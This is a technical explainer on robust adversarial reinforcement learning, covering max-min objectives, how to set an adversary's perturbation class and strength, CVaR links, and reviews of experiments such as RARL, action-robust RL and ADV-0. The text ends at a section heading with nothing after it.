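# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: training agents against learned adversaries and testing them under perturbation

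## Agents, adversaries and what "robust" means

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains an agent to keep doing its task when conditions differ from those in training or when another party works against it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The robust adversarial version adds a second learner to the environment. The agent with the task, such as a simulated robot learning to walk, is called the protagonist. The second learner, called the adversary, chooses disturbances, such as shoves to the robot's feet, and earns reward when the protagonist does badly.

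A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. It maps each state (for the walking robot, joint angles and speeds) to an action, or to a set of probabilities from which the agent draws an action. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. A problem with one agent and fixed rules for how states follow from actions is a Markov decision process, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

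Finding that policy takes a great many trials. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) calls training on physical machines too expensive, dangerous and slow. The usual alternative is a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. A simulator uses fixed numbers for the mass of the torso, the friction of the floor and so on, and training fits the policy to those numbers without rewarding it for coping with others. A walker trained on simulated carpet may therefore fall over on ice. Other actors cause the same problem. If the simulated drivers or players always behave in one way, the agent learns to treat that behaviour as fixed, and its policy may work badly when the behaviour changes.

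### Model error as an opponent

Control engineers met this problem first. In H-infinity control, a branch of robust control, the designer represents the gap between model and machine as an extra disturbance input and builds a controller to withstand the worst disturbance instead of a typical one, in effect treating nature as an opponent. Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning, with a disturber that learns the worst disturbance while an actor learns the best control. They chose this over simply adding random noise because modelling errors, unlike independent noise, produce disturbances that correlate strongly over time. For example, a pendulum heavier than its model pulls the wrong way on every swing.

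In an earlier conference version of the work, Morimoto and Doya trained two controllers, one standard and one robust, to swing a 1 kg pendulum upright with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The standard controller needed fewer swings on that pendulum, but only the robust controller succeeded on a 3 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.3. These results match the theory's prediction, though one changed setting is weak evidence. In a simpler linear version of the task, the learned controller came close to the H-infinity solution, which can be calculated exactly in that case.

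Pinto and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks and simulated walkers, hoppers and swimmers, with an adversary that pushes on chosen points of the body. Their argument rests on an explicit hypothesis that a policy that withstands all disturbances will also withstand changes between training and test. This is plausible in part because high friction acts like an extra force against the direction of motion. But the adversary has to be able to produce a force that resembles the change. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that an adversary that only alters the agent's actions covers only changes in the dynamics that altered actions can imitate.

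### The game and its worst case

The formal object behind all of this is the zero-sum Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with a second player. At each step both players observe the state and choose an action at the same time. The state and the two actions together determine the reward r and the probabilities of the next state. The protagonist receives r and the adversary receives −r. Write μ for the protagonist's policy and ν for the adversary's. The expected return to the protagonist is then

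J(μ, ν) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the training objective is

max over μ of min over ν of J(μ, ν).

For each protagonist policy, the inner minimization finds the adversary that leaves the protagonist with the lowest return. The outer maximization then selects the protagonist policy for which this lowest return is highest. The adversary's policies range over a perturbation class, the set of disturbances that the designer allows it to produce, and every quantity below depends on how the designer defines this class.

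A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that when one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose solution is the best response. Finding the worst adversary for a finished policy is therefore a standard reinforcement learning problem, though it may be hard. The problem is not standard while both players are still learning, because each player's environment changes as the other's policy changes.

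Two further definitions follow. The worst-case return of a policy, W(μ), is the lowest J(μ, ν) that any adversary in the class can force on it. Its exploitability is the distance between that figure and the best worst-case return available to any policy:

exploitability of μ = (max over μ′ of W(μ′)) − W(μ).

It is zero for a policy that solves the max-min problem and positive for every other.

Suppose the adversary can do nothing except choose among three conditions, and only two controllers exist.

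| Controller | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Average | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 55 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 0 |

A and B have the same average, but B scores higher on the max-min objective. A has an exploitability of 55 because an adversary who finds condition 3 can limit it to 10.

It is possible to test all the conditions when there are three, but not when the adversary can apply a continuous range of forces at every time step. The return against any particular adversary is never below the worst case, W(μ), so a test against that adversary gives only an upper bound on W(μ). This bound is loose when the adversary is weak, and it is exact only when the adversary is a true best response.

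*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994), the paper that brought these games into the field, shows how loose the bound can be. Littman trained four policies to play soccer on a four-by-five grid, then froze each one and trained a challenger to beat it. One policy learned by Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm, against an opponent that moved at random. It won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent, 26.1% against a hand-built player and none against its challenger. A second Q-learning policy, trained against another learner of the same design, had the best result of the four against the hand-built player, winning 76.3% of its games, but it also won none against its challenger. The other two policies came from minimax-Q, an algorithm that plans for the opponent's most damaging reply, and they won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games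 against their challengers. An optimal policy would win half its games, so these two were still exploitable, but far less so than the Q-learning policies.

### When max-min equals min-max

Those zeros arise partly because Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in Littman's soccer game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Whether a policy may randomise also matters for the objective itself.

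In max-min the protagonist commits first and the adversary replies. Swap the order, to min over ν of max over μ, and the protagonist gets to reply. Replying can't hurt, so max-min is never larger than min-max. In the table above the two agree at 65, because B in condition 3 is a saddle point, a pair from which neither side gains by changing alone. In general (μ*, ν*) is a saddle point when, for every μ and ν,

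J(μ, ν*) ≤ J(μ*, ν*) ≤ J(μ*, ν).

Game theorists call such a pair of policies a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, and they call its return the value of the game. The protagonist policy in the pair has zero exploitability.

Rock, paper, scissors has no saddle point among deterministic policies. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a player gets −1 by committing to a fixed move first and 1 by replying to the opponent's, so max-min is −1 and min-max is 1. If both players can randomise, the two values meet at 0, with each player choosing each move with probability one third. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that randomising also makes the two values equal in every discounted two-player zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, draw on a later extension to continuous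 actions, which holds under suitable conditions, and warn that equality can fail if the players may use only deterministic policies.

The value of the game is also a benchmark for returns. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a game that alternates between two states whatever the players do, with γ at 0.9. In one state the players play matching pennies, where the protagonist gets 1 if the two choices match and −1 otherwise. In the other, the protagonist gets 0 or 3 for its first action and 2 or −1 for its second, depending on the opponent's choice. Starting from the pennies state, the value of the game is 4.74. A protagonist that picks its first action 80% of the time earns 6.71 against an opponent that picks its own first action 25% of the time. This return exceeds the value of the game because the opponent is playing badly. Against a best response, the same protagonist averages −0.6 on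 each visit to the pennies state and 0.4 on each visit to the other, for a worst-case return of −1.26 and an exploitability of 6.0.

Shapley's theorem covers all randomised policies, whereas deep reinforcement learning searches over the weights of one network of fixed size. J is neither concave in the maximising player's weights nor convex in the minimising player's, and Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that a saddle point between two single networks might not exist. They search for probability distributions over networks instead. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that max-min equals min-max for a class of neural-network policies, but for an adversary that tampers with the reward rather than one that pushes the robot. Without a saddle point, max-min is still the sensible target for a protagonist whose policy its owner will fix before deployment,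 but there is no guarantee that two learners adapting to each other have a point at which to settle.

### What papers mean by "robust"

Tessler and colleagues use the worst-case definition, in which a robust policy maximises reward under a bad or even adversarial model. Many papers also use "robust" to mean good average performance across varied conditions, or small variation between training runs. A method can easily achieve one of these without the others.

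The average depends on how the conditions are weighted. With the equal weights used in the table, the controllers tied. If condition 3 comes up one time in ten and the other two are equally likely, A averages 91 and B about 72, so someone who runs the controller thousands of times and can absorb the failures should prefer A. Domain randomisation aims for a good average of this kind by training across environments whose parameters are drawn at random from a range the designer chooses. Pinto and colleagues object that it assumes a known distribution over the parameters, and that many policies with a good average will still fail in some environment.

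A worst case depends on which conditions are in the class, although it doesn't require weights on them. If we remove condition 3, A's worst case becomes 100 and B's becomes 70, so the ranking flips although neither controller has changed. A claim of worst-case robustness that doesn't state the class is therefore incomplete, and I would say close to meaningless.

Conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst α per cent of outcomes, is a compromise between the two. Pinto and colleagues adopt it as their formal goal and use the adversary's maximum force as a proxy for α, reasoning that a stronger adversary pushes training towards lower percentiles. They offer this as an intuition and do not derive it.

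Variation between runs is a property of the training method, not of any single policy. The same algorithm can produce a very different policy when the random seed changes. Pinto and colleagues report that only a small fraction of runs on one of the standard simulated walkers yield a stable gait, so they trained 50 policies per task and compared them percentile by percentile. This comparison is useful to anyone who has to pay for the runs. But a method that produced controller A every time would be perfectly consistent between runs, and every copy would still drop to 10 in condition 3.

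*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "robust" to describe results across seeds, returns under changed mass and friction, and returns against an adversary trained afresh on the frozen protagonist. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. The paper does list robustness and training stability as separate gains, so a reader can at least ask for separate evidence of each.

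## Deciding what the adversary may do, and how strongly

The designer has to choose the perturbation class before training. This means deciding where the adversary can act and how strongly.

### Where the adversary acts

When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment draws the next state s′ from a distribution P(s, a). An adversary can interfere at any point in this step. In the table below, w is a force, ā is an action the adversary picks, α is a number between 0 and 1, ŝ is a false reading from the permitted set B(s), ξ is a list of physical parameters from a range Ξ, and ψ is the policy of the other actors.

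| Place | Formula | A fault it represents | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on the body | s′ drawn from P(s, a, w) | Gust of wind | Miscalibrated sensor |
| Action, by takeover | Robot executes ā with probability α, otherwise a | Sudden push | Miscalibrated sensor |
| Action, by blending | Robot executes (1 − α)a + αā | Steady drag, wrong mass | Blow to a part that no motor moves |
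| Observation | a drawn from μ(ŝ), s′ from P(s, a) | GPS error | Worn tyres |
| Parameters | s′ drawn from P_ξ(s, a), ξ fixed for the run | Wrong friction or mass | Gust halfway through the run |
| Other actors | s′ drawn from P_ψ(s, a) | Driver who cuts in | Icy road |

Pinto and colleagues let the adversary apply forces to the robot's body. The designer can then target the robot's weak points, but this requires a simulator that accepts outside forces and someone who knows where the weak points are.

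The two action formulas come from Tessler and colleagues, who wanted a class that a single number, α, could define. In the takeover version, the adversary can turn P(s, a) into any mixture of 1 − α parts of the ordinary next-state distribution and α parts of the distribution that some other action would have produced. It therefore can't cause a next state that the robot's own motors couldn't have caused, which rules out many real accidents. Under takeover, some deterministic policy is always optimal and max-min equals min-max even among deterministic policies, whereas the best policy under blending may have to randomise. Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic networks for both versions and acknowledge that this is suboptimal for blending.

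A third variant adds the disturbance to the chosen action. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) have the robot execute a + δ, where no component of δ may exceed ε in size. They intend δ to cover control errors, outside disturbances and the gap between the simulator and the real robot.

An adversary that falsifies observations changes what the agent sees without directly changing the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In their example, a car plans its route from an inaccurate GPS reading and drives into a wall. The error affects the car's true position only through the car's own actions. In their experiments, B(s), the set of observations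 the adversary may show the agent in state s, contains every reading whose components all lie within ε of their true values.

Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns nothing once the adversary mislabels the states, while a policy that acts at random earns as much as before because it ignores the labels. They also prove that in some of these problems no memoryless policy is best from every state. Smoothing the policy so that similar readings lead to similar actions helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) imagine a valley with a short narrow bridge and a long wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog the agent should take the wide one, and it has to plan for its own future misreadings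 to recognize this.

The same perturbation can define two quite different classes of adversary, depending on whether it changes the agent's observation or the state of the environment. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compute a damaging false observation and then set the simulator to a state that would produce it. An observation attack makes a driving agent perceive the next car as closer than it is, whereas their method moves the car closer, so the agent has a new situation to get out of.

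An adversary that sets physical parameters chooses the values ξ that most reduce the agent's performance, whereas domain randomisation draws them at random. Both require the designer to specify Ξ, the set of allowed values, and Tessler and colleagues object that there is no clear way to obtain it. Action adversaries don't need an explicit Ξ, but they still implicitly define a set of variations, which may exclude the changes in mass and friction used in the test. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this limitation of their own work in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*.

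### Caps and clipping

The simplest limit on strength is a cap, such as Nie and colleagues' ε. An engineer can check the cap against physical measurements. For example, if the strongest gust on record exerts 5 newtons, the cap is 5 newtons. But the adversary isn't penalized for force below the cap, so it has no reason to use less than the maximum whenever more force does more harm.

Simulators usually clip actions to a permitted range, and Vinitsky and colleagues explain that clipping only the sum of the agent's and adversary's actions can let the agent cancel the adversary's effect. They limit the agent to between −1 and 1 and the adversary to between −0.25 and 0.25. If the program clipped only the sum, the agent's network could output 1.25. The sum would be 1 if the adversary subtracted 0.25, and if it added 0.25, the program would clip the sum from 1.5 to 1. The adversary would have no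 effect, and the agent would have learned to run its motors at full power instead of learning to cope with disturbances. If the program clips each player's action separately, the agent's 1.25 becomes 1 before the adversary subtracts 0.25, and the robot executes 0.75.

Separate clipping lets the executed action reach 1.25, which is more than the agent could command alone. The simulator has to accept that value, or the old problem returns there. Blending avoids out-of-range actions because a weighted average of two actions within the range stays within it, but the program still has to clip each player's output before averaging.

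### Prices and the H-infinity gain

The alternative to a cap is a price. The adversary may push as hard as it likes but pays for it, so at each step its reward is

−r − λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the components of the disturbance and λ is the price. An adversary of this kind saves its effort for the moments when a push does the most damage.

The idea comes from H-infinity control, in which the designer picks an output y that should stay small, such as a pole's angle from the vertical. The H-infinity gain measures how much the controlled system can amplify a disturbance in the worst case. For a system that starts at rest,

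gain² = the largest value of (Σ‖y_t‖²) / (Σ‖w_t‖²) over all disturbances that are not zero throughout.

The gain is at most g exactly when Σ‖y_t‖² − g²Σ‖w_t‖² is at most zero for every disturbance. This expression is also the total reward of an adversary that receives ‖y_t‖² at each step, minus a penalty of g²‖w_t‖² for the disturbance it applies. So a designer who finds a controller against which this adversary can't get a positive total reward has proved that the gain is at most g.

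Suppose a system's output is always three times the disturbance w, so its gain is 3, and the adversary's reward is the squared output minus a penalty of λw². If λ is 10, the reward is 9w² − 10w² = −w², and the adversary does best by applying no disturbance. If λ is 8, the reward is w², and the adversary will increase the disturbance without limit. All linear systems have this threshold. Simulated robots mostly don't, because extra force adds nothing to the adversary's reward once the robot has fallen. But the example shows why λ is hard to set, since a small change in it can move the adversary from no disturbance to a very large one.

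Capping the disturbance and penalizing its size also lead to different guarantees. A cap supports a statement such as "no disturbance below 5 newtons brings the return below this figure". A penalty supports a bound on the gain, which covers disturbances of every size but permits harm that grows with the square of the disturbance. In the H-infinity game, the protagonist's payoff contains the same penalty term with the opposite sign. If the term appears only in the adversary's payoff, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the saddle-point results for zero-sum games don't automatically apply. The same is true of the semi-cooperative adversaries that Schott and colleagues describe, which receive part of their reward for keeping disturbances small.

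### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, try to do without λ. They had earlier used a quadratic penalty and adjusted it during training. Their new method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), uses the ratio J₁/J₂ as its objective, where J₁ is the expected discounted total of the task's costs and J₂ is the expected discounted total of ‖w‖². The adversary tries to raise this ratio and the controller tries to lower it.

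They take the logarithm, which turns the ratio into a difference, and the adversary then adjusts its network in the direction

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂,

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. What counts is now the percentage change in each quantity. Making every push 1% larger raises J₂ by about 2%, so it pays only if it raises the cost by more than 2%. Multiplying the formula by J₁ gives ∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)∇J₂, which is exactly the update of a priced adversary with λ = J₁/J₂. CoDRA is, in other words, a price that resets itself to the current cost per unit of disturbance. The controller's update keeps its old direction and changes only in length, because Lee and Lee neglect the controller's indirect effect on J₂. Whatever the method achieves, it achieves by changing the adversary.

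J₁/J₂ only loosely resembles the H-infinity gain. The gain is a maximum over all disturbances, while J₁/J₂ describes one controller facing one adversary, and Lee and Lee state that it gives no H-infinity guarantee. Some task cost remains even without a disturbance, so an adversary could drive the ratio, as defined, to infinity by pushing less and less. In practice, Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator to keep the updates stable, which also removes this infinite payoff.

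CoDRA was tested on two balancing tasks with 20 training runs each. In the harder one, a cart balances a pole made of two links, and the adversary could push the upper link with a force of up to 5. The same cap applied to an ordinary adversarial baseline in the style of Pinto and colleagues. Under a constant test force of 4, CoDRA's controllers had an average cost of 2.63 and let the pole fall in 8% of episodes. The baseline's average cost was 5.13, and every method compared with CoDRA in the main test let the pole fall in at least 54% of episodes. On the easier task, with a single pole, CoDRA did no better than the baseline or training with no adversary. Its average cost without a disturbance was higher (1.91 against about 0.6 for both), but the runs varied enough that chance could explain the difference.

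Lee and Lee conclude that regulating the adversary helps most where an unregulated one would do the most damage. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because it rests on only two tasks. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, because the baseline trained its players in alternating blocks of ten episodes while CoDRA updated both at every step.

### Too weak and too strong

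Both extremes of adversary strength are useless, as the takeover formula shows. At α = 0 the adversary never acts, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. At α = 1 the agent never acts, so every policy, even one that does nothing, has the same worst-case return and an exploitability of zero. A perfect exploitability score can therefore mean that the designer made the game impossible for the agent.

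Where the useful range lies depends on the task. Tessler and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on a simulated one-legged hopper and tested the results, with no adversary present, on body masses that training had not included. Takeover worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and did worse on either side. Blending showed no clear pattern. They then carried α = 0.1 over to other robots, mostly with success, but on a task that only involves balancing a pole the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. One of their two explanations is that an adversary this strong prevents the agent from solving the task. (The other is that settings tuned on the hopper simply didn't suit the pole.)

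Lee and Lee's results support this. They also used α = 0.1 on their version of the single-pole task, and with no disturbance the takeover and blending controllers had costs of 4.24 and 8.17, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. A balancing task leaves little room for wrong actions, so a tenth of the control may be a lot to give the adversary.

But a collapse in training doesn't prove that the limit is too high. Zhang and colleagues trained the hopper with false observations at every step, with ε at 0.075 on a normalised scale. The agent scored 6 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an agent with ordinary training. A different method at the same ε, which penalises the policy for changing its action when the reading moves within B(s), produced agents that scored over 3,500 unattacked. They scored over 1,200 under the strongest of five attacks, while the ordinary agent scored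 734 under its strongest attack. So policies that could cope with the disturbance existed, but the first training method failed to find one.

The training score is no better a guide, since it may be low only because the agent is weak or high only because the adversary is weak. For this reason, Vinitsky and colleagues chose their training settings by average return on a separate set of changed masses and frictions, and kept another set for the final test. This is sensible, but it selects settings for their average performance under the validation conditions rather than their worst-case performance.

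### Other actors and plausible behaviour

Caps and penalties on force make little sense when the adversary is another driver, because a car that swerves across three lanes to hit the agent may stay well within its mechanical limits. Such a car is a poor adversary for training because real drivers almost never do this, and because the agent may be unable to avoid the crash whatever it does.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a system called ADV-0 that charges the adversary for being unusual instead of for being forceful. The starting point is a model of ordinary traffic, trained in advance, which gives each possible path Y of the other vehicle a probability P_prior(Y) in a given traffic scene. The adversary tries to lower the driving agent's return J, but pays in proportion to how far its own distribution of paths departs from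 the traffic model. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The best adversary under these terms has an exact formula:

P_adv(Y) = P_prior(Y) × exp(−J(μ, Y)/τ) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and τ, the temperature, sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for departing from the traffic model. A path that has probability zero in the traffic model also has probability zero in this distribution, however much harm it would do.

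Suppose 99% of drivers in a scene stay in lane, which gives the agent a return of 50, and 1% cut in, which gives it 40. The adversary cuts in about 7% of the time at τ = 5, 60% at τ = 2, and more than 99% at τ = 1. The temperature therefore controls the adversary's strength, as ε or λ does elsewhere.

ADV-0 approximates this formula by having the traffic model propose a set of paths for the other vehicle. A quick geometric calculation compares each path with the agent's recent paths to estimate the return the agent would get. The system then picks a path at random, favouring those with low estimated returns, and the agent trains against it. Between rounds, the system adjusts the traffic model towards the more damaging path in each of many pairs, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to keep it close to ordinary traffic. Because the adversary targets the agent's whole return,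 it also finds failures other than crashes, such as stalling at a junction.

One experiment varied the temperature τ and got the best results at 0.1. With τ close to zero, the adversary always chose the worst path, and the agents ended up worse, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early in training. With τ at 5, the attacks were so mild that the method became little more than domain randomisation.

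A comparison between ADV-0 and a cruder heuristic attacker gives better evidence that an adversary's strength isn't all that matters. Against a trained driving agent, the heuristic attacker caused collisions in 70% of scenes and ADV-0 in 41%. Yet averaged over five kinds of test traffic, agents trained against ADV-0 crashed in 24% of scenes, compared with 29% for agents trained against the heuristic attacker and 32% for agents trained on replayed traffic. Even when tested against the heuristic attacker, agents trained against ADV-0 crashed in 22% of scenes, while agents trained against the heuristic attacker crashed in 28%. These averages cover six training algorithms with five runs each, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the differences. A 24% crash rate is still very high, though the test scenes are deliberately hard.

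The paper also offers a theorem that is meant to link training to real roads. It says that the return in real traffic is at least the return against the adversary minus

(√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)) × √(average KL divergence),

where V_max is the highest value any state can have. The direction makes sense, since an adversary that stays closer to ordinary traffic gives a tighter bound. The size is another matter. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, the factor in front of the square root is about 140 times V_max, so the subtracted term exceeds V_max unless the divergence is below roughly 0.00005. An adversary that behaves noticeably differently from ordinary traffic will be far above that. The case for ADV-0 therefore rests on its test results, which include fewer near misses in dangerous scenes taken from recorded traffic (63% of scenes, against 90% for agents trained on replay).

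### How far a claim reaches

If one perturbation class contains another, the worst-case return in the larger class can't be higher than in the smaller one. A bound that holds for all pushes up to a force of 5 therefore holds for pushes up to 2 at the same place. It doesn't cover a force of 6 or a faulty sensor.

Robustness sometimes carries over to conditions outside the class, but not reliably. Lee and Lee trained CoDRA's controllers against forces on the upper link, then changed the masses of both links. The controllers had the lowest average cost in eight of nine mass combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, their cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for controllers trained with takeover, a gap that an average over all nine would have hidden.

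The shared vocabulary makes such limits easy to miss. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes its subject, false observations, from work on changed dynamics, which is also called robust reinforcement learning. A usable claim has to state where the adversary acts and how strongly, for example "against any disturbance added to the motor commands, up to a quarter of the agent's own maximum, by an adversary that sees the true state". Without these details, a reader can't tell which adversaries a later test should include, or whether a failure in that test contradicts the claim.

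## Training the agent and the adversary together

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the algorithm by Pinto and colleagues that gave the field its name, trains the protagonist and the adversary in turns. Once the designer has fixed the perturbation class, both policies start as neural networks with random weights. RARL freezes the adversary and updates the protagonist several times, then freezes the protagonist and updates the adversary several times. It repeats this cycle for a set number of rounds.

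```
give protagonist μ and adversary ν random weights
repeat N_iter times:
    repeat N_μ times:                  (ν frozen)
        simulate a batch of runs of μ against ν
        update μ from (state, μ's action, r)
    repeat N_ν times:                  (μ frozen)
        simulate a new batch of runs of μ against ν
        update ν from (state, ν's action, −r)
return μ and ν
```

Every simulated step yields a state, an action from each agent and a reward r. Each agent's update uses the state and that agent's own action, with r as the protagonist's reward and −r as the adversary's. Because the protagonist's update leaves out the adversary's action, the protagonist learns about the adversary's force only through its effects on the protagonist's body and reward. Each update needs a fresh batch of runs because the old batch came from a policy that has since changed.

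The main practical advantage of training the players in turns is that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train each one against its frozen opponent without modification. Most earlier methods for Markov games, including Littman's minimax-Q, solve a small game between the two players' possible actions at each iteration. Pinto and colleagues reject this approach because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of actions, and a robot's motors have a continuous range of actions.

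If the cycle converges, it reaches a saddle point, at least with respect to small changes in the weights. But convergence isn't guaranteed, and the updates can be unstable. The lengths of the turns, N_μ and N_ν, probably matter too. During a long turn, a player can tune itself to an opponent that is about to change, while a short turn may leave it only partly adapted.

### Why the adversary learns

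Pinto and colleagues train the adversary alongside the protagonist, although it would be simpler to push the robot at random or to train an adversary once and leave it fixed. They reject a fixed adversary because the protagonist could overfit to it. For example, a walker that always gets the same shove from behind can learn to lean backwards, and may then fall over when the shove doesn't come.

Pinto and colleagues argue against random pushes because there are too many possible disturbances to sample. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, the adversary chooses six force components at every step, each of which can point in one of two directions. Suppose only one of the 64 combinations of directions does serious harm. Random forces produce it in one step out of 64, and twice in a row about once in 4,096 tries. A learned adversary can find the combination and repeat it. They compare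 this to hard-example mining, which means training a model on the examples it currently gets wrong.

The argument is plausible, but the RARL experiments don't test it, because they compare RARL only with training that has no disturbance. Training a third group of robots with random forces of the same size would have shown how much of the benefit comes from the adversary's learning rather than from disturbance alone.

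### The link to conditional value at risk

Pinto and colleagues' formal goal, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is milder than the max-min objective of RARL's game. They imagine a distribution over transition functions, one for each way in which the test conditions might differ from the simulator. Let ρ be the policy's expected return under one of these functions. The goal is to maximise

E[ρ | ρ ≤ Q_α(ρ)],

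where Q_α(ρ) is the cut-off below which the worst fraction α of the values lie. If ten equally likely floors give a walker returns of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, the ordinary mean is 55 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 15. At α = 0.1 it is 10, which is also the worst case.

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) pursue this goal directly by drawing masses, frictions and other settings from a distribution that the designer specifies, simulating a run with each draw, and updating the policy only on the runs whose returns fall in the worst fraction. In tests on a one-legged hopper, policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass was slightly different, while a policy trained on masses averaging 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, did well across the whole range tested. Pinto and colleagues object that nobody can list every parameter that might differ between the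 simulator and the world, but they didn't compare RARL with EPOpt.

RARL has no such distribution. It uses the adversary's maximum force in place of α, but has no way to convert a force into a percentile. Equally hard pushes on the foot and the torso may do very different amounts of damage, so a given force cap doesn't correspond to a single value of α. *ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls RARL's CVaR objective "only an informal one".

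An exact link does exist for a different kind of adversary. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, consider an adversary that multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor of its choice. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any possible run must not exceed a budget η. They prove that the worst expected result this adversary can force is exactly the CVaR at α = 1/η. (This CVaR is taken over the runs of one environment, whereas Pinto and colleagues define theirs over many environments.)

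With a budget of 10, the adversary can make any run at most ten times as likely as before. It does the most damage by giving all the probability to the worst tenth of the runs, and the mean over those runs is the CVaR at 10%. In a small example from *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021), the adversary raises the probability of a bad transition from 0.1 to 1. This tenfold increase uses up the whole budget, so the adversary can't interfere again in that run.

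RARL's adversary differs from Chow and colleagues' in three ways. Its cap applies to each step separately, so it can push with full force at every step. It can also cause movements that would never happen in the undisturbed simulator, whereas Chow and colleagues' adversary only changes the odds of things that could happen anyway. Finally, RARL's adversary acts on the current state alone. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that in the exact version of Chow and colleagues' adversary, the altered probabilities must in general depend on the history of the run.

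Godbout and colleagues trained an adversary with the exact kind of budget and let it observe how much of that budget remained. They updated the adversary twice for every update of the agent, to keep it close to a best response. They tested the method on a small grid where the shortest path to the goal runs beside lava and the agent moves at random 10% of the time. With budgets of 1, 25 and 100, corresponding to α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01, the agents kept further from the lava as the budget grew, as the optimal policies do. Some runs still ended with poor policies. The theorem gives the value of the game's solution but does not guarantee that training will find it. For RARL, even a perfect solution would have no known α, so its objective is better read as a worst case over capped forces.

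### The experiments

Pinto and colleagues' 2017 preprint covers five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The published version adds a sixth, a four-legged robot called Ant. InvertedPendulum is a pole that a moving cart has to keep upright. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, Hopper has one, and Swimmer is a chain of three links in a thick fluid. All the robots except Ant move in two dimensions.

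Both players use networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and learn by trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much a single update can change a policy's action probabilities. The baseline is TRPO without an adversary. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return, with no adversary present, for the best of each method's 50 policies.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Force components | Baseline | RARL |
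|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 2 | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 6 | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 3 | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 2 | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 4 | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Ant | All four feet | 8 | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

The paper suggests giving the adversary "super-powers", such as changing the friction mid-run, but in these experiments the adversary only applies forces. The paper doesn't give the maximum force for any task, so readers can't tell from the paper alone exactly what the policies are supposed to withstand. In the simulated environments that Pinto released as code, the user sets the maximum by hand, and the pendulum example uses 6.

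The comparison may also have been uneven. Both methods trained for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. But one RARL iteration contains N_μ protagonist updates, and the paper doesn't report N_μ. If it was more than 1, RARL's protagonists may have had more training than the baseline's.

### Results with no disturbance

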